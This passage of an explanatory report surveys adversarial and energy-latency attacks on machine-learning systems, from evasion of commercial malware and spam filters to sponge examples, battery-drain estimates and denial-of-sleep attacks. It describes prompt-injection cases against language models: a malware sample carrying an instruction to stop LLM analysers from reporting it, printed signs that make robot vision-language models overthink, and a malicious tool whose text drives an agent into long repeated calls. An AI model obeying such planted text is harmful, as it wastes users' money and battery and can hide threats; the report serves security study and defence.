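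Differences between individual devices may matter more than quantisation. Two cameras running the same model can receive different images because of dust on a lens or a different mounting angle. An attacker can allow for this by optimising an example over many simulated angles and viewpoints, a method that NIST calls expectation over transformation. The changes to the input usually have to be larger to work across all of them.

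### Demonstrations against commercial products

Researchers have used these shortcuts against commercial security software. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records how a team at the security firm Skylight found a string of text that made Cylance's malware detector miss malicious files when it was appended to them. The same string worked on many files, so an attacker who had it would not need to run a new search for each piece of malware.

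PromptRiskDB describes another case in which researchers used the gradients of a proxy model to alter malware. The files kept their malicious payload, and most evaded the real antimalware model.

A third demonstration exploited scores that a product revealed by accident. AVID traces it to a 2019 conference talk about the email filter sold by Proofpoint, a security company. The filter wrote its spam scores into email headers. An attacker who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the scoring model, find out which words improved an email's score, and write emails that scored well.

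Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the flaw as low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. An outsider could see the filter's scores by emailing a nonexistent address and reading the headers of the bounced message. Customers could prevent this by having the filter check recipients first. The company also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers used a second filter, which adapted to each recipient in real time.

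Proofpoint's technical argument is sound, though the company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. A surrogate goes out of date when the target changes, and an example that works on one recipient's filter may fail on another's. A camera maker that ships the same fixed model to every customer has neither advantage.

According to NIST, the Cylance and Proofpoint demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

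### What real attackers do

The fraudsters on record have used much cruder methods, such as the masks and deepfakes that ID.me found in 2020. In a later case that NIST reports, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driver's licences past ID.me. US prosecutors said in 2022 that this was part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

The best-known evidence about phishing comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a joint paper by researchers and practitioners. The 100 adversarial phishing pages described earlier come from this study, and attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring. These tricks take little effort, and a detector that compares logos has little to compare if the logo is missing.

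A phishing page also has to fool the person who opens it. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people real pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others as fake. How far attackers can change a phishing page therefore depends on what the victim will believe, and this limit can be much looser than a few steps of pixel brightness.

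Attackers have also begun to target language models that analyse malware. MITRE ATLAS describes a malware sample called Skynet that contained a written instruction meant to stop such a model from reporting it. The instruction failed against every model that the security company Check Point tested. Other records in the ATLAS catalogue include instructions hidden in documents and malware that gets commands from a language model. None of these attacks involves a step-by-step search for an adversarial example.

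### Are optimised query attacks only a laboratory concern?

Critics of this research argue that attackers have easier options. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) makes the same point about systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't normally query these systems, and attackers can't freely change the features of network traffic because they depend on one another. Simple changes made blindly are more practical because they need no queries or knowledge of the model.

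*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) questions the evidence from supposedly real attacks, most of it drawn from ATLAS. Some of these attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. Ordinary security measures would have largely prevented others, and academics carried out some without malice.

This is good evidence that crude methods are common and often sufficient, but weaker evidence that nobody searches with queries. Square Attack and the Boundary Attack compute no gradients, so an attacker could use either without contradicting the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might try random changes to a file and keep the best one. Someone who keeps cropping a phishing page until the detector lets it through is also searching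 with queries, and you can't tell from the finished page how many versions failed.

The way companies collect cases can hide the most successful attacks. The detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe treats a page as phishing if it is highly confident that the page imitates a known brand, and as harmless if its confidence is low. It sends only the pages in between to analysts, who would never see an optimised attack that pushed the confidence low enough. A sample of uncertain pages, such as the 4,600 in Apruzzese and colleagues' study, is therefore likely to contain partly successful evasions and miss the best ones.

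Companies may also not disclose incidents. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an anonymous survey of practitioners, found that evasion and poisoning attacks occur in practice and gave an estimate of incidents the media had not covered. However, such self-reports are poor evidence of how the attackers worked.

The lack of reported cases is some evidence that attackers rarely run searches against online services, because a service can log every query and several thousand near-identical images should leave traces. It is weaker evidence about searches on a camera at the attacker's desk, which leave no trace with the maker or the victim. If the attacker later uses the result against someone else's camera, the victim sees only a single missed alert.

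## Why do some inputs take far more energy than others?

The battery estimates for the doorbell camera assume that every query uses 1 joule. An ordinary image classifier does use nearly the same energy for every image, because it does almost the same calculations each time. A model that reads or writes text can do far more calculations for one input than for another of the same size. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) call the difference between average and worst-case energy use the energy gap, and in *Sponge Examples* they searched for inputs close to the worst case.

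They start from the physics of a chip:

energy = (static power + dynamic power) × time

Static power is what a chip draws whenever it is switched on. Dynamic power goes into switching its circuits, so it rises with the share of them that are active. Someone who controls only the input can raise energy use by activating more of the circuits or making the calculation take longer. A chip can't be more than fully active, but the running time can grow much more, since a model that generates text can continue until it reaches a length limit.

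### Why an ordinary image classifier barely varies

A typical classifier scales or crops every image to a fixed size. Each layer then multiplies a fixed number of values by a fixed number of weights, so a picture of a burglar takes as many multiplications as a picture of an empty porch.

The small differences that remain come from zeros. Many image networks apply a step called ReLU after each layer, which replaces negative values with zero. If a layer produces (3, −2, 0.5, −1), ReLU turns it into (3, 0, 0.5, 0). Because multiplying by zero always gives zero, a chip built to skip zeros can avoid half of the multiplications that use these four values, as well as moving the zeros to and from memory. If an input makes all four values positive, the chip has to do all of this work. A chip that multiplies zeros like any other number uses about the same energy for both inputs.

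Shumailov and colleagues estimated the savings by simulating a chip that skips zeros. On ordinary photographs, ResNet-18 used 87% of the energy it would need without the optimisations, and DenseNet-161, another image network, used 71%. An input that produced no zeros could therefore raise energy use by at most about 15% on ResNet-18 and 41% on DenseNet-161.

The increases from real attacks were far below those limits. With full access to seven image networks, Shumailov and colleagues raised the simulated energy use by 2% to 4%. On MobileNet-v2, a network designed for phones, it rose from 85.1 to 87.5 millijoules per image. The differences were too small to measure reliably on a real graphics processor (GPU). If the doorbell camera's energy per query rose by 3%, a full battery would last for about 35,000 queries instead of 36,000.

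### Why flat images leave fewer zeros

The images that produced the fewest zeros had large areas of uniform colour. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) explains why. Each filter in a convolutional layer responds to a pattern such as an edge. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts the responses by amounts fixed during training, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

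Suppose a filter's responses to a detailed image are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and its responses to a flat one are −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, because there is little pattern to find. If batch normalisation adds 0.5, the responses to the detailed image become −2.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and ReLU sets two of them to zero. The responses to the flat image become 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and ReLU sets none to zero. With a shift of −0.5 instead, every response to the flat image would become zero after ReLU. Müller and Quiring found that upward shifts were more common in networks such as ResNet.

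This explanation led to two attacks that take much less effort. One picks the photographs from an existing collection that produce the most non-zero values in the model, and the other generates images of almost uniform colour with a little random noise. The table gives the average share of values that stayed above zero after ReLU.

| Images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
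| Random noise | 49.5% | 44.0% | 49.7% |
| Ordinary photographs | 59.2% | 51.7% | 51.1% |
| Sponge examples from a genetic search | 66.8% | 59.3% | 58.1% |
| The 100 best photographs | 68.0% | 57.5% | 55.1% |
| Almost uniform colour | 71.0% | 60.0% | 57.8% |

Müller and Quiring measured these shares but did not measure energy. In the earlier simulation, a 9-percentage-point rise on ResNet-18 came with about 3% more energy, so the 12-point rise in the table might mean about 4%. An attacker gains little from this. A camera facing a blank wall may be close to its worst case even without an attack.

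In sponge poisoning, an attacker tampers with training so that ordinary inputs also produce fewer zeros. This requires far more access than sending queries.

### Early exits, extra boxes and spikes

Some image systems save energy by doing less work on easy inputs, which increases the difference in energy use between easy and hard ones. A network with early exits can return an answer partway through if its confidence is already high enough. Suppose a network has ten blocks that use equal energy and one exit after the third, and that 70% of ordinary images leave there. The average image then uses 5.1 blocks' worth of energy. An image that never triggers the exit goes through all ten blocks, using about twice the average and 3.3 times as much as an easy image. This worst case uses roughly as much energy as the same network without exits.

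DeepSloth, an attack on networks with early exits, makes small changes to an image that push the class scores at each exit towards equal values, so confidence stays too low for the network to stop early. A label-only evasion search could have a similar effect by accident, because it submits many images that lie close to the decision boundary, where the network's confidence tends to be low.

An object detector can also do extra work after its neural network finishes. The network proposes many overlapping boxes that might contain objects. The detector discards boxes with low confidence, then compares the rest with one another to remove duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression. If no boxes overlap enough to be removed, 20 boxes take 190 comparisons and 2,000 boxes take 1,999,000.

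The Phantom Sponges attack exploits this step by adding one pattern to the camera's images, which makes the detector propose many extra boxes while still finding most of the real objects. The neural network does no extra work, so the added delay comes from the comparisons. If the network takes 30 milliseconds and the attack lengthens the comparisons from 1 millisecond to 30, the total rises only from 31 to 60 milliseconds.

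The artificial neurons in a spiking network communicate in brief pulses. The chip does most of its work only when a neuron fires, so an input that triggers more pulses uses more energy. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) estimates how much more energy such inputs would use on a research chip called Loihi-1.

In a survey presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Rathnasuriya and colleagues group these attacks by whether the input changes the amount of calculation in one pass through the model (as with early exits), the amount of output that later steps must process (as with extra boxes), or the number of passes. The largest increases come from models that write text, because they make one pass for each piece of text.

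### More tokens per word

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Unfamiliar strings take more tokens than familiar words. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a rare 16-letter word takes 4 tokens when spelled correctly and 7 with one typing error. A meaningless string of the same length can take 16.

The model's work can grow faster than the number of tokens, because generating each new token requires processing information from all the earlier ones. Suppose each earlier token adds one unit of work. With 4 input tokens and 4 output tokens, generating the output takes 4, 5, 6 and 7 units, or 22 in total. With 16 of each, each output token takes from 16 to 31 units, or 376 in total. Four times as many tokens take about 17 times as much work. Real models also do a fixed amount of work per token, so the true increase would lie between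 4 and 17 times.

### Longer outputs

The length of the output matters even more, because the input doesn't directly limit it. A translation model writes one token at a time until it produces an end token or reaches a maximum length. Each token takes another pass through the model, which is the most energy-intensive step, so an input that delays the end token causes more passes. If a sentence normally takes 10 output tokens and an unusual input leads to 300, the model makes 30 times as many passes.

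An attacker can make a text classifier process more input tokens even if it returns only a label, which can't be lengthened.

### How Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge examples

Their rules fixed the size of the input, so an attacker could not simply add characters to a text or pixels to an image. They considered three kinds of attacker:

- A white-box attacker can estimate how many operations each input will need.
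- An interactive black-box attacker can send unlimited queries and measure the time or energy each one takes.
- A blind attacker can't measure anything on the target and has to reuse sponge examples made for another model.

Someone can become an interactive attacker by buying a doorbell camera and connecting it to a power meter. An attacker who can only stand in front of another person's camera is usually blind, meaning they can't measure how much energy it uses.

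For text, they used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients:

1. Create a pool of random texts of the chosen size.
2. Run each one through the model and record its cost.
3. Keep the most expensive 10%.
4. Make new texts by joining the left part of one survivor to the right part of another, and change some of the words or characters at random.
5. Repeat with the new pool.

Step 2 can assess each input by its estimated number of operations, its measured time or its measured energy. Energy readings were steadier than time readings, which varied with what else the hardware was doing. Texts that the search selected for their long processing time on a GPU also increased energy use on the simulated chip.

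This search doesn't need the model's label or confidence score, and it doesn't have to stay close to an original input. The attacker can send gibberish as long as the system accepts it.

### What the search achieved

The table gives the energy GPU sensors recorded for several tasks and, for comparison, the increase on the simulated chip. White-box attackers made all these sponge examples.

| Task and input size | Ordinary text | Random text | Sponge example | Increase on the GPU | Increase in simulation |
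|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar, 15 | 2.9 J | 3.0 J | 3.2 J | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| Resolving pronouns, 15 | 4.3 J | 13.5 J | 38.1 J | 8.9 times | 4.8 times |
| Resolving pronouns, 50 | 6.0 J | 81.0 J | 159.9 J | 26.6 times | 14.2 times |
| English to French, 15 | 9.5 J | 25.8 J | 41.0 J | 4.3 times | 4.7 times |
| English to German, 15 | 8.6 J | 13.3 J | 238.7 J | 27.8 times | 30.8 times |
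| English to Russian, 15 | 33.2 J | 91.5 J | 876.9 J | 26.4 times | 25.3 times |

In the longer pronoun task, random text alone raised energy use by a factor of 13.5, so an attacker could do great damage without any search. In the German translation task, random text raised it by a factor of only 1.55, and the search accounted for most of the increase.

The extra energy in the German case came mainly from longer running times. An ordinary input took 0.09 seconds and a sponge example took 2.09, while the average power rose only from about 95 to 114 watts. (The paper labels these times as milliseconds, but a GPU limited to 250 watts can't use 8.6 joules in 0.09 milliseconds.)

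These searches were much longer than most evasion searches. Shumailov and colleagues ran them for 1,000 rounds with a pool of 1,000, or up to a million trials. In their tests, though, smaller pools and about 100 rounds seemed to achieve nearly as much on some tasks. An attacker can also send a finished sponge example repeatedly, unless the system stores and reuses earlier answers.

### Do sponge examples transfer?

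A blind attacker was much less effective. Shumailov and colleagues made sponge examples for one English-German translator and sent them to three other translators. The examples raised GPU energy use by a factor of 41 on the original model, but by factors of only 2.8 for French, 1.8 for a newer German model and 2.7 for Russian. The increases were similar on an ordinary processor and on the simulated chip.

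In the earlier white-box tests, random text raised GPU energy by 2.7 times for the same French model, 2.8 times for the Russian one, and 1.4 times for the newer German model, which the table above leaves out. The two sets of figures are from separate experiments, so small differences mean little. Still, they suggest that a blind attacker may gain little by using sponge examples instead of random characters. Sponge examples made for one model do take more energy than ordinary text on another, but the extreme increases depended on access to the target model.

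### The Azure case

Shumailov and colleagues also ran an interactive black-box attack on a live service, Microsoft's Azure translator. They knew nothing about the model and used only the response time. Each text was 50 characters long, although the service accepted up to 10,000. They ran a pool of 500 candidates for 50 rounds, or up to 25,000 queries, and repeated the whole search four times. Including other tests, they sent about 200,000 queries.

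All four searches found texts that were far slower to translate. The slowest took about 6 seconds, roughly 6,000 times the average of about 1 millisecond for ordinary text. Some translations ran to thousands of characters. The service gave the results confidence scores above 0.9, so a filter for low-confidence answers would not have caught them.

The ratio of 6,000 compares the slowest candidate, which took 6 seconds, with the average ordinary text, which took 1 millisecond. That baseline is unusually short. An ordinary short translation took about 90 milliseconds on the researchers' own GPU, so Azure may have had much faster hardware or been returning stored answers. A delay of 6 seconds is about 67 times as long as 90 milliseconds.

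Stored answers also seem to have affected the search. Texts that got slow responses in one round sometimes got fast ones in the next, so the pool needed new slow texts. Shumailov and colleagues suspected a cache but could not confirm it.

The researchers could not measure Azure's energy use, but they estimated that it probably also rose by a factor in the thousands, because energy and time had risen together on their own hardware. It is reasonable to guess that energy use rose, but the estimated factor is no more reliable than the 1-millisecond baseline. They reported the problem to Microsoft, and sponge examples were later added to MITRE's catalogue of attacks in a joint effort with the company.

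### How much to trust a simulated figure

Two versions of the same paper show how much a simulated increase in energy use depends on what the simulator counts. In Shumailov and colleagues' first version, from June 2020, an ordinary text in the grammar task used 4.3 millijoules on the simulated chip, and the best sponge examples used 87, about 20 times as much. In the May 2021 version, for the same task and input size, an ordinary text used 505 millijoules and the best sponge examples used 584, about 1.16 times as much.

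The simulated energy for ordinary text was more than a hundred times higher in the later version, which made a large ratio much harder to reach. The paper's headline claim also changed, from increases of 10 to 200 times to increases of about 30 times. The later figures are more credible because they roughly agree with the GPU readings on most tasks.

Even the GPU readings cover only the processor. A small device also spends energy on its sensor, memory and radio, so the same increase in computing would raise its energy per query by a smaller factor.

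### Robots that read signs

Attackers can also lengthen the output of newer models. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they usually write more for harder problems. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, used this against models that take an image from a robot's camera and reply in text. The attacker places a readable sign in view, and the model reasons about the words on it as well as the road. The model was told to give its decision in one short sentence.

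Han and colleagues developed their texts on one model, Gemma3, using another genetic algorithm. Testing each candidate in full was slow because the good ones could take more than 80 seconds. They found that the words in the first 32 tokens of a reply predicted well how long the whole reply would take, so they ran only the most promising candidates to the end.

They then tested the four best texts on 3,000 road images that the search had not used. They also printed a text on A3 paper and put it about two metres from the camera of a small robotic vehicle in an office.

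| Model | Slowdown with text added to road images | Slowdown with a printed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3, used to develop the texts | 2.25 to 6.96 times | 2.03 times |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 times | 2.06 times |
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 times | 4.74 times |

The often-quoted slowdown of nearly seven times was measured on new scenes, but with the same model the researchers used to develop the texts. The results for Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL are a better guide to what an attacker could achieve without knowing which model the robot uses. The printed-sign figures are less certain because they come from one static indoor scene and three repeated measurements.

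The slowdown also varied greatly between images, so the method of averaging matters. On a subset of 100 images, Han and colleagues divided the average time with the text by the average time without it. By this measure, Gemma3 took 16.75 times as long with one text, but a few very long replies can dominate such an average.

Random text in the scene changed the response time by no more than 4% on any of the models, while text that encouraged step-by-step reasoning slowed Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL by about a third. In one example, replacing random text with optimised text lengthened the reply from 115 to 714 tokens and the response time from 8.2 to 47.7 seconds. The time per token barely changed, so the delay came from the longer reply.

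Han and colleagues measured time and tokens but not energy. They ran the models on data-centre GPUs, and the vehicle was not driving itself during the test. The results show that a sign can delay an answer, but not how much of a robot's battery the delay would use.

### Agents that keep calling a tool

Limiting the length of each reply doesn't limit the total work if the model can produce many replies for one request. An agent is a system in which a language model calls outside tools, such as a weather service, and uses the results to decide what to do next. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker controls one of those tools.

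In one attack, a malicious tool caused the agent to make a series of long calls before it returned the correct result. The attacker changed only the text that the tool showed to the agent, not the model or the user's request. Since the agent usually completed its task, the user might notice only the delay or the bill.

The largest increase was 658-fold, from an average of 87 output tokens per request to 57,255. Each reply was limited to 16,384 tokens, so reaching that average took at least four replies. The smallest increase Zhou and colleagues report was about 66-fold. With Llama-3.3-70B, one of the six models, the agent produced an average of 81,830 tokens per request and still completed 96.2% of tasks in one test, compared with 98.1% when the tool was benign.

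Energy use rose by 100 to 560 times. Zhou and colleagues calculated this from the measured power of real GPUs, so it is much stronger evidence than the Azure estimate. However, they ran the agents in a controlled simulator, not a commercial product. The ratios are also large partly because ordinary replies were only 87 tokens long, which is very little work for a large model.

The attack requires control of a tool that the victim's agent chooses to use, which an ordinary customer sending queries doesn't have. Where the model runs also matters. If a phone sends its requests to an agent in a data centre, the data centre supplies nearly all of the extra computing energy, and the phone spends extra energy mainly on waiting for the answer.

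## How fast can queries drain a battery-powered device?

A battery lasts as long as its stored energy divided by the average power the device draws, and queries add to that power:

battery life = stored energy / (background power + query rate × energy per query)

A coin cell rated at 225 milliamp-hours and 3 volts holds 0.675 watt-hours, or 2,430 joules. Suppose it powers a small sensor that normally draws 0.1 milliwatts on average, so that the cell lasts 281 days, and that each extra query takes 1 millijoule.

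An evasion search of 10,000 queries would use 10 joules, or 0.4% of the cell's energy, and shorten its life by a little over a day. At ten queries a second, the search would take 17 minutes. An attacker who kept querying at that rate would add 10 milliwatts, a hundred times the background power, and empty the cell in 2.8 days.

### Measured values for a small chip

The 1 millijoule figure is only an assumption. The usual benchmark for such devices is MLPerf Tiny, which Banbury, Reddi and colleagues (2021) present in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* as the first industry-standard test suite for very low-power machine learning. Its four tasks are spotting keywords, detecting a person, classifying small images and detecting anomalies. Testers connect an energy monitor to the device, measure five times and report the median energy per inference (one run of the model). *Benchmarking Energy and Latency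 in TinyML* (2025) objects that these measurements include other activity, which distorts the figure for inference alone, although that activity also drains the battery.

*Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2022) measured a model that recognises two spoken words, running on a microcontroller, a chip that combines a simple processor with a small memory. The last two columns apply the paper's results to the coin cell.

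| Software | Time per query | Energy per query | Share of the cell used by 10,000 queries | Life under non-stop queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | 488 ms | 54.2 mJ | 22% | 6.1 hours |
| Optimised code | 46 ms | 5.1 mJ | 2.1% | 6.1 hours |
| Optimised code with an operating system and a machine learning framework | 49 ms | 9.5 mJ | 3.9% | 3.5 hours |

Even the most efficient version uses five times the assumed energy. Optimising the code cuts the energy used by a search tenfold but doesn't protect against non-stop queries. The board draws about 110 milliwatts whenever it runs the model, so faster code only gets through more queries. The operating system shortens battery life further by running parts of the board that the model doesn't need.

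A device running on a real coin cell would probably shut down before reaching these lifetimes. At 3 volts, 110 milliwatts is a current of 37 milliamps, which is more than a small coin cell can supply for long.

*Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022) says that this class of chip can run on a coin cell for months, if not years. The chip can last that long only if it sleeps almost all the time. With the optimised code, the cell can power about 476,000 queries, or one every 51 seconds for 281 days, if it powers nothing else.

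The chip's speed also limits the attacker's query rate. In tests reported in *Edge Impulse* (2022), a model that recognises spoken keywords took 139 milliseconds to prepare the sound and 323 to classify it on a small Arduino board, which allows about two queries a second. Detecting a person took 755 milliseconds, not counting the time to prepare the input.

The person detector in Zhang and colleagues' study needs 21 times as many multiplications as their two-word model. If energy use rose in proportion, each image would take about 0.11 joules. This estimate is rough, because Zhang and colleagues found that a layer with twice as many operations as another could run faster.

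### Waking, sensing and transmitting

A query also uses energy for steps other than running the model. Suppose the coin-cell sensor uses 1 millijoule to wake up, 3.9 to record sound and 5.1 to run the optimised model, for a total of 10. If the model detects a keyword, the sensor sends a radio message, which uses another 50 millijoules.

The energy per query now depends on the model's answer. A label-only search stays close to the decision boundary, so perhaps half of its queries trigger a message. A search of 10,000 queries would then use 350 joules, or 14% of the cell, of which running the model would account for only 51 joules. An attacker who wanted to drain the battery would do better to play a recording of the keyword repeatedly, which requires no search and uses 60 millijoules each time.

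This extra energy use also makes sponge examples less effective. Doubling the model's energy from 5.1 to 10.2 millijoules raises a query's total energy by half if there is no message, and by less than a tenth if there is one.

### Phones

A phone stores far more energy. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) gives battery capacities of 4,575 milliamp-hours for a Pixel 8 and 3,279 for an iPhone 14. At the voltages in the paper, that is about 64,000 and 46,000 joules.

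Image queries barely affect such a battery. In a test by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, a phone classified 10,000 small images 100 times over and used 16% of its charge. A search of 10,000 queries would therefore use about 0.2%. (The paper also gives the total as 100,000 images, which would make each query ten times as expensive.)

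A language model uses far more energy. Guégain and Coignion ran 18 versions of small language models on the two phones and measured how much charge they drew from the battery. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters used about 0.25 joules per generated token on the iPhone, calculated from their carbon emissions figure. Moving to a larger model in the same family, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, raised energy per token by 132% on average. *AgentStop* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which a model with 2 billion parameters used about 3 milliamp-hours per 100 tokens on an iPhone 14 Pro, or 0.1% of the battery.

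At these rates, a full battery lasts roughly 1,000 to 1,800 replies of 100 tokens. A search of 10,000 queries would use five to ten full charges, so even an attacker who only wanted the model to give a wrong answer would drain the phone several times.

The search would use less energy if the model answered with a single word, but the model would still have to read the prompt. *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that three of the five models tested used three to six times as much energy per prompt token as per generated token. Part of the energy used to read a prompt is fixed, so short prompts use more energy per token. Ordinary wording also mattered, because prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or used an aggressive tone consistently increased the number of tokens, though by very different amounts on different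 models.

How fast the battery drains depends on how hard the phone can work. In *MNN-AECS* (2025), 20 typical conversations used between 6% and 25% of a phone's battery in less than 15 minutes. At that rate, a full charge would last less than an hour at worst and about four hours at best. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) suggests a similar range for a different workload, training a language model on an unplugged phone, which drew about 4.3 watts more than when idle. One training run used 80% of a charge, which takes about 2.9 hours at that power.

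### How much life do costlier inputs take away?

So far the attacker has sent more queries, not costlier ones such as sponge examples. Let *s* be inference's share of the device's average power before the attack, and *r* the factor by which the attack raises inference energy. The rest of the device draws the same power as before, so the total rises from 1 to (1 − *s*) + *s* × *r*. This gives:

remaining life = 1/(1 + *s*(*r* − 1))

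The table uses three values of *r*. The first two are the smallest and largest increases estimated for spiking networks, and the third is close to the largest increase that sponge examples caused in a translation model.

| Inference's share of power | *r* = 1.09 | *r* = 2.6 | *r* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 86% | 26% |
| 30% | 97% | 68% | 10% |
| 80% | 93% | 44% | 4% |

A 9% increase hardly matters on any device, but a 30-fold increase is serious even where inference uses only a tenth of the power.

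The formula assumes that the attacker controls every input. If only one input in ten is a sponge example with *r* = 30, the average input uses 3.9 times the normal energy, and a device with *s* = 0.3 keeps 53% of its normal battery life instead of 10%.

It also assumes that the device can keep up. Most large increases come from longer running times, and a processor that was already busy a tenth of the time can do at most ten times as much work. Beyond that limit, the device delays or drops some inputs. With *s* = 0.3, its remaining life can't fall below 27%, however long each input takes to process.

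### Measured and estimated loss from crafted inputs

The clearest measurement on a real battery comes from Feng, Han and colleagues (2022), in *LLMEffiChecker*. They installed Google's T5, a language model that can translate, on a Samsung Galaxy S9+ with a 3,500 milliamp-hour battery. They used their tool to insert a character into a single English sentence so that the model would keep generating text instead of ending its translation. Translating the altered sentence 300 times used 30% of the charge, compared with less than 1% for the original.

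At that rate, about 1,000 translations would drain the phone's battery. This result comes from only one sentence, one model and one phone. The battery display may be too coarse to show accurately how much charge the original sentence used, so the ratio of more than 30 is approximate. The slow translations probably also kept the phone running for much longer, in which case other parts of the phone used some of the charge.

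Feng and colleagues' tool has a white-box version and a black-box version, which looks for important words without using gradients. Feng and colleagues don't say which version produced this sentence. The difference matters little for T5, because anyone can download the model and prepare the sentence on their own computer. An app maker's privately trained model would be harder to attack this way.

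The evidence for spiking networks is weaker. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* gives the attacker white-box access to three networks, which recognise digits, spoken numbers and hand gestures. The stronger attack, which uses a separate change for each recording, raised estimated energy by 1.5 to 2.6 times and left the label unchanged in at least 98% of cases. For gestures, however, a data-centre GPU took about four minutes to find each change, so the attack can't keep up with a live sensor.

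The more practical attack adds the same pattern to every recording. It raised estimated energy use by 9 to 24 percent and lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points, which might reveal the attack. For the gesture network, estimated energy use rose from 8.98 to 9.79 millijoules per recording. At one recording a second, that adds about 70 joules a day.

Without an attack, this network would use 776 joules a day and drain a 2,430-joule coin cell in 3.1 days. The attack's extra 70 joules a day would shorten that to 2.9 days. That figure assumes queries arrive faster than the device could record them, since each gesture recording lasts 1.45 seconds. If the device processed recordings one after another, the attack would add 48 joules a day.

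The researchers estimated this energy by counting operations between neurons and multiplying by a published figure for the Loihi-1 chip; they did not measure it. They left out the power that the chip draws regardless of the input, and including it would make the relative increase smaller. They suggest that an attacker could produce the fixed pattern with a light in front of the camera or a steady sound near the microphone, but they tested the pattern only by changing the data. A real light would have to flicker in the right way, because the cameras they have in mind register only changes in brightness.

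### Tampering before the device is sold

An attacker who can only send queries cannot carry out sponge poisoning, but the studies on phones and wearables show that small energy increases are hard to detect on real devices.

Wang and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the training data for MobileNetV3, a small image network, and ran the resulting model on two phones. On the newer phone, which has a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor, reported battery use rose from 16% to as much as 21%. They also recorded the current leaving the battery, but adding up those readings gives a different result.

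| Model on the newer phone | Reported battery use | Battery use implied by the current |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16% | 22.7% |
| Weak tampering | 17% | 22.9% |
| Medium tampering | 20% | 22.2% |
| Strong tampering | 21% | 23.5% |

The tampered models drew more current but finished 9% to 13% sooner, so the total charge hardly changed. The phone was slowing itself down to limit heat, perhaps by different amounts in different runs. The reported rise of five percentage points may therefore not be real. Wang and colleagues could not reach a firm conclusion for the older phone, which had a Snapdragon 845.

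Paul and Kourtellis (2023) found a clearer effect in *Sponge ML Model Attacks of Mobile Apps*. They repeated each test 20 times on a Samsung S20 and a Nexus 5, and the tampered models drained the battery 15% faster and took 13% longer to run on average. The attack requires a malicious app with full control of the phone, and such an app could drain the battery much faster by keeping the processor busy.

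The two studies differ on which devices are most at risk. Wang and colleagues think newer processors are more vulnerable because they have hardware that skips zeros. Paul and Kourtellis saw larger increases on the Nexus 5, the less powerful of their two phones. Each study tested only two phones, so neither claim is well established.

Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, trained tampered models on the kind of movement data that wearables collect. They report higher energy use and longer delays, but they ran the models on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Some of the energy readings were close to zero, probably because the models used too little energy for the software to measure. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how long a watch battery would last.

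### Keeping a device awake

An attacker can also drain a battery without affecting the model. In a denial-of-sleep attack, the attacker stops a device from entering its low-power state, for example by sending radio messages that it has to receive and check. Even invalid messages work, as long as the device stays awake to reject them. If the coin-cell sensor's receiver draws 15 milliwatts, keeping it on empties the cell in less than two days.

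Many devices that run models have a similar weakness. To save energy, they keep a low-power detector always on and run a larger model only when the detector is triggered. A smart speaker checks for a sound that might be its wake word before it analyses speech, and a doorbell camera checks for motion before it classifies an image. An attacker who can trigger the detector controls how often the device runs the larger model, which uses more energy.

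Suppose the doorbell camera's motion sensor and standby circuits draw 1 milliwatt, and movement wakes the camera seven times a day. At 1 joule per query, the camera uses about 93 joules a day, and its 36,000-joule battery lasts 385 days. The battery lasts 4.1 days if movement wakes the camera every ten seconds, and 10 hours if it wakes the camera every second.

The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, and a plastic bag on a string might be enough. By contrast, a sponge example that raised the model's energy use by 4% would have almost no effect on this camera's battery life, because inference normally uses less than a tenth of the camera's power.

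The same formula covers both attacks if *r* includes the number of queries as well as the energy each one uses. Waking the camera every ten seconds instead of seven times a day raises *r* to more than 1,200, far higher than any sponge example for an image classifier does.

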